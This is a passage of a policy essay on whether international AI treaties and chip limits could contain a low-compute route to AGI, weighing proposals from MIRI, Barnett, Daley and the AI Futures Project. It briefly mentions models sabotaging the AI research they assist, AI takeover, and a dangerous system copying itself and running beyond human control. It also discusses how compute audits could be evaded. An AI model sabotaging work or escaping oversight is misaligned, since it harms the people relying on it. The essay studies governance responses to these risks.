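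The treaty body would also need to know when to lower the limits. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, might help. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who prefers perplexity to counting computation because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. But OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the company's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining. A treaty body that tracked only perplexity would therefore have seen little reason to lower the limits.

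Lowering the limit would add little if a new paradigm needed 200 chips, because the draft already forbids unmonitored clusters of that size and the difficulty is finding them. If the paradigm needed only a single gaming card, the limit would have to cover nearly everyone's computer. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

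Scher and colleagues also considered a harsher policy of scrapping existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it. They decided against this so that people could keep using current AI systems. Scrapping AI chips would be a strong defence against a paradigm that needs scaling up, but it would barely affect a team working on a gaming graphics card.

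### Acting before chips and models spread

In *The Closing Window*, presented at a machine-learning workshop in Seoul in 2026, Peter Barnett argues that governments should protect their ability to restrain AI even if they don't want to use it yet. He lists 15 developments that could take that ability away. He considers four of them reversible, such as states refusing international inspections, and six difficult to reverse, such as chips spreading to too many owners. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new paradigms, and the development, public release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

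All five would require erasing information that already exists. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Developers also make many copies during training. Even if a government deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it could not prove this to a rival, because verifying deletion is an unsolved problem. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop anyone from training such models.

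He also warns that governments won't be able to see a point of no return coming. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a system will be able to do before it exists. He recommends a few fairly cheap measures now:

- find out where existing AI chips are, and enforce export controls better
- require new chips to report their location in order to work
- discourage direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres
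- keep the manufacture of chips in few hands
- make developers report what their systems can do, especially in AI research

The advice about small buyers is most relevant to low-compute research. A university group that rents eight H100s leaves records with the cloud company, while a group that owns them leaves almost none. But renting reduces law-abiding researchers' privacy somewhat, and the advice wouldn't affect anyone who already owns a suitable machine.

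Barnett calls the danger from new paradigms "more speculative" than the danger from ordinary progress, and none of his recommendations deals with it specifically. His case for acting early is strong where early action can still keep something scarce, but weaker for a paradigm that needs only consumer hardware, which is already widespread. In that case, governments could keep only the method itself scarce, and they don't know what that method is.

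Acting early on chips could also backfire if governments stopped research but kept building data centres. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, has proposed Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause software progress while greatly expanding their computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. If the deal broke down, the extra chips would make the resulting AI progress much faster. They would also speed up progress if a small team discovered a paradigm that needed scaling up, because any government that left the treaty would already have the clusters to run it.

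### Limiting AI systems that can do research

A capable AI research assistant could help develop any kind of AI, including kinds that need little computing power. Restricting such assistants is therefore one of the few preventive measures that could slow all three kinds of progress.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The delay would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. It would also postpone the time when a model could sabotage the research it was helping with.

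The US government has shown that it can quickly cut off access to a company's models. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), in the summer of 2026 the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before a wider launch. De Mooy objects that officials acted without published criteria or deadlines. A treaty that relied on such powers would need clearer rules, at least so that other governments could tell whether the United States was applying them.

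How much these restrictions would slow research depends on how much AI already contributes to it. After studying Anthropic, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, which covers the report and its critics, notes that METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. The writer Ramez Naam replies that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain should speed up research less than the last. Both sides are discussing companies with huge clusters, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for a team with sixteen chips.

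A nine-month rule for companies wouldn't apply to such a team, which could also avoid the restrictions by downloading a model that is already public. Limiting access would therefore work best if it began before anyone openly released a model that could do useful AI research with little human help.

### Settling for advance warning

Some proposals ask for much less than a ban. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes one he calls reciprocal warning. The United States and China would tell each other before starting any training run above an agreed amount of computation. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could go on building more powerful AI.

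Daley thinks this could appeal to two rivals who expect the race to continue, as long as neither believes a small lead will become permanent. Each would give up some secrecy to avoid being surprised. But a country that expected to win decisively would have no reason to warn anyone, and that expectation is common among people who think ASI is coming.

The arrangement would reveal nothing about small projects, because they would stay below the level at which they must be declared. Daley acknowledges that better algorithms could let a compliant run produce the result the threshold was meant to prevent. If a new paradigm needed scaling up, the declaration might be the first sign that it existed. The declaration would have to come early, though. Daley writes that a government gets "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

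Governments could try to cover smaller projects by demanding more access, but this could make agreement harder, as Daley's main argument explains. Inspections reveal secrets as well as violations, so a government that fears spying will restrict them. The restrictions leave doubts, which opponents of the treaty use to demand stricter inspections, and the fear of spying grows. Low-compute research would be especially likely to worsen this cycle, since opponents could always point out that a decisive project might fit in one room.

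Daley suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, so that they can argue from shared evidence. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Joint tests could at least establish how often inspectors miss small projects, which nobody has measured.

#### Moving computing power away from research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposes a way for companies to slow down without shutting anything off. Each company would log all its computing work, sort it by purpose, and publish the totals after an outside auditor had checked them. It would then limit the share of its computing used to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and most of the difference goes to serving customers.

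They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. They published quickly and aren't very confident in the details.

Their plan looks useless against small projects at first because its margin of error is too large. In the fuller version on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen claim that auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In a company with 100,000 H100s, that is 6,000 chips, or 375 clusters of sixteen. Two of the cheating methods that worry them most are using computers outside the company and labelling capabilities research as something else, and a small team could easily do either.

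But the website also suggests that each report describe about 30 projects that the company claims are unrelated to capabilities, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use. Reports might appear every two weeks. If 11 per cent of the company's chips did such work, as in the example after the cut, a mislabelled project on sixteen chips would have this chance of appearing:

```
share of the sampled work:      16 / 11,000             ≈ 0.15%
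in one report of 30 projects:   1 − (1 − 0.0015)^30     ≈ 4%
in a year of 26 reports:        1 − (1 − 0.0015)^780    ≈ 68%
```

That is surprisingly good, although an auditor would still have to recognise what the work was, and the company would have to describe it honestly. Auditors can't use the method to learn anything about a team outside the participating companies, and a cap on research computing might lead some frustrated researchers to join such a team.

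Companies may also need the government's help to agree on such a cap. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat a joint promise to slow down as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection.

### After somebody makes the discovery

If a researcher found a dangerous method and reported it through the system in MIRI's draft, her government could secure the work with ordinary police powers. Securing it would be hard if the government protected the project or the country had never joined the treaty.

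The draft agreement provides increasingly severe measures for such cases. According to a separate MIRI post on countries outside the agreement, these begin with sanctions, followed by cyber operations and then seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy a project while trying to limit the harm to others. The measures could apply to any country credibly moving towards ASI, whether or not it had joined.

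These measures suit a project that takes years and sits in a large data centre. Sanctions are slow, and Byrnes thinks a new paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to producing ASI within two years. An attack on sixteen chips would be quick, but it would fail if one copy of the software survived elsewhere. Leaders would also have to order the attack on weak evidence, and the target might be a legitimate laboratory.

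Deterrence has the same weakness, because a threat does little if violators expect nobody to find out. *The Closing Window* argues that states must expect others both to detect violations and to respond to them. Barnett thinks that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI programmes would probably be willing to enforce the rules on others. He may be right, but they would still have to detect the violations.

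#### Countries that stay outside

MIRI proposes incentives for countries to join the coalition. Members could use its data centres for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines to make them, and members might ban imports of their AI services. Since chips wear out and become obsolete, MIRI expects these countries' stock of chips to shrink.

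The draft's rule against helping with banned research would also apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who emigrated to continue such work would risk arrest. For low-compute research, this is the most important part of the policy, because a country without chips could still benefit greatly from a few people with the right idea.

A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters, but it would keep its researchers and their knowledge. If it raced for ASI after leaving, it would still be subject to the coalition's measures.

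MIRI grants that progress in algorithms outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but says a country with little computing power would need many years to get that far. That seems reasonable for language models, but it is only an assumption for other paradigms, where a shortage of chips might not matter.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that defy such rules. These examples aren't entirely reassuring, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions.

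There is better evidence that outsiders would slow down if the leaders stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow the Americans. Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models, copy techniques that already work, and smuggle chips. A halt would gradually leave followers with nothing new to copy, but it wouldn't slow a team pursuing its own idea.

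### Preparing for a system that appears anyway

None of these measures can rule out someone building a dangerous system on a few chips, so governments could also prepare for one. They could do this without knowing who is building the system or how it works.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends measures that would be worth having even if the feared risks never materialised (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Some would speed up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. Others concern better information. The paper discusses the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents involving their most advanced models within 72 hours, including incidents with models used only inside the company. A rule written for leading developers might not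 apply to a team of four, but officials who had practised handling such reports would be better prepared for an unexpected one.

Scher and colleagues don't think defences can replace a ban. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could get capable AI before defenders had fixed every important system. An ASI might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

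Once a dangerous system could copy itself and run without people, governments would have only desperate options left. Barnett cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet. He thinks even these might not work, since some data centres are shielded.

Preparation therefore seems most useful for the period between the first worrying system and a superintelligent one, if there is such a period. Monitoring large clusters would also help then. A system that runs on one graphics card is dangerous partly because somebody could run a hundred thousand copies of it, which would still take many chips.

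### Are limits on chips still worth having?

Some people conclude that a low-compute route to AGI would defeat any treaty based on chips. Byrnes comes close to this view, since he expects that knowing about every large data centre would help only slightly against the kind of AI he fears. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects such treaties for a different reason. It says that counting and capping AI as if it were a weapon is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, including computing power, factories, talent and energy. This argument doesn't depend on a low-compute route to AGI. Such a route would actually weaken it, because countries would then have less reason to compete over chips.

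MIRI thinks limits on chips are still worth having, but not enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues expect that their whole agreement, including its restrictions on research, would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. With limits on chips alone, they write, AI could keep improving through better algorithms. Studies of language models give some support to the view that chip limits would at least slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that the length of task a model can complete grew with training compute at about the same rate in two model families with different algorithms, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The paper's model implies that slower growth in computing power would also delay later abilities. Epoch AI's evidence that the largest algorithmic advances depended on scale also supports this view. Both findings come from the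 current paradigm, so they support the case for chip limits only if AGI also comes from that paradigm or from another that needs scaling up.

The disagreement is partly about how likely a cheap paradigm is in any one year, and partly about how long the treaty has to last. With invented probabilities, the chance that no such system appears during a halt would be:

| Chance of a cheap AGI each year | During a 5-year halt | During a 20-year halt |
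|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% |

Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years is closest to the bottom row. Someone who accepts it could still want a treaty, because halting large language models for five years would leave a good chance that nothing else arrived in that time. But MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, which would require the yearly chance of something else arriving to be very low, either already or because of the restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues give no figure for that yearly chance.

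The third group thinks restrictions would do more harm than good. Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian version in *Radical Optionality*, which the writer Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". Governments would enforce existing laws and otherwise encourage voluntary standards. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan worry more about the risks, but they stress that slower progress could delay cures and make robotic labour less abundant. They prefer to prepare now and aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harms.

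Supporters of restraint share some of these concerns. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international limits could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Progress that built up during a pause could also arrive all at once, before society has adapted. The essay still concludes that people should try hard to make restraint possible.

Restrictions on low-compute research make most sense if a low-compute route to AGI is plausible but so hard to find that discouraging a few capable teams could delay it by years. The case for restrictions is weaker if the chance of such a route is low, because governments would then be watching neuroscientists and programmers to prevent something that probably wouldn't happen. It is also weaker if the chance is very high, since some team would eventually succeed whatever the law said.
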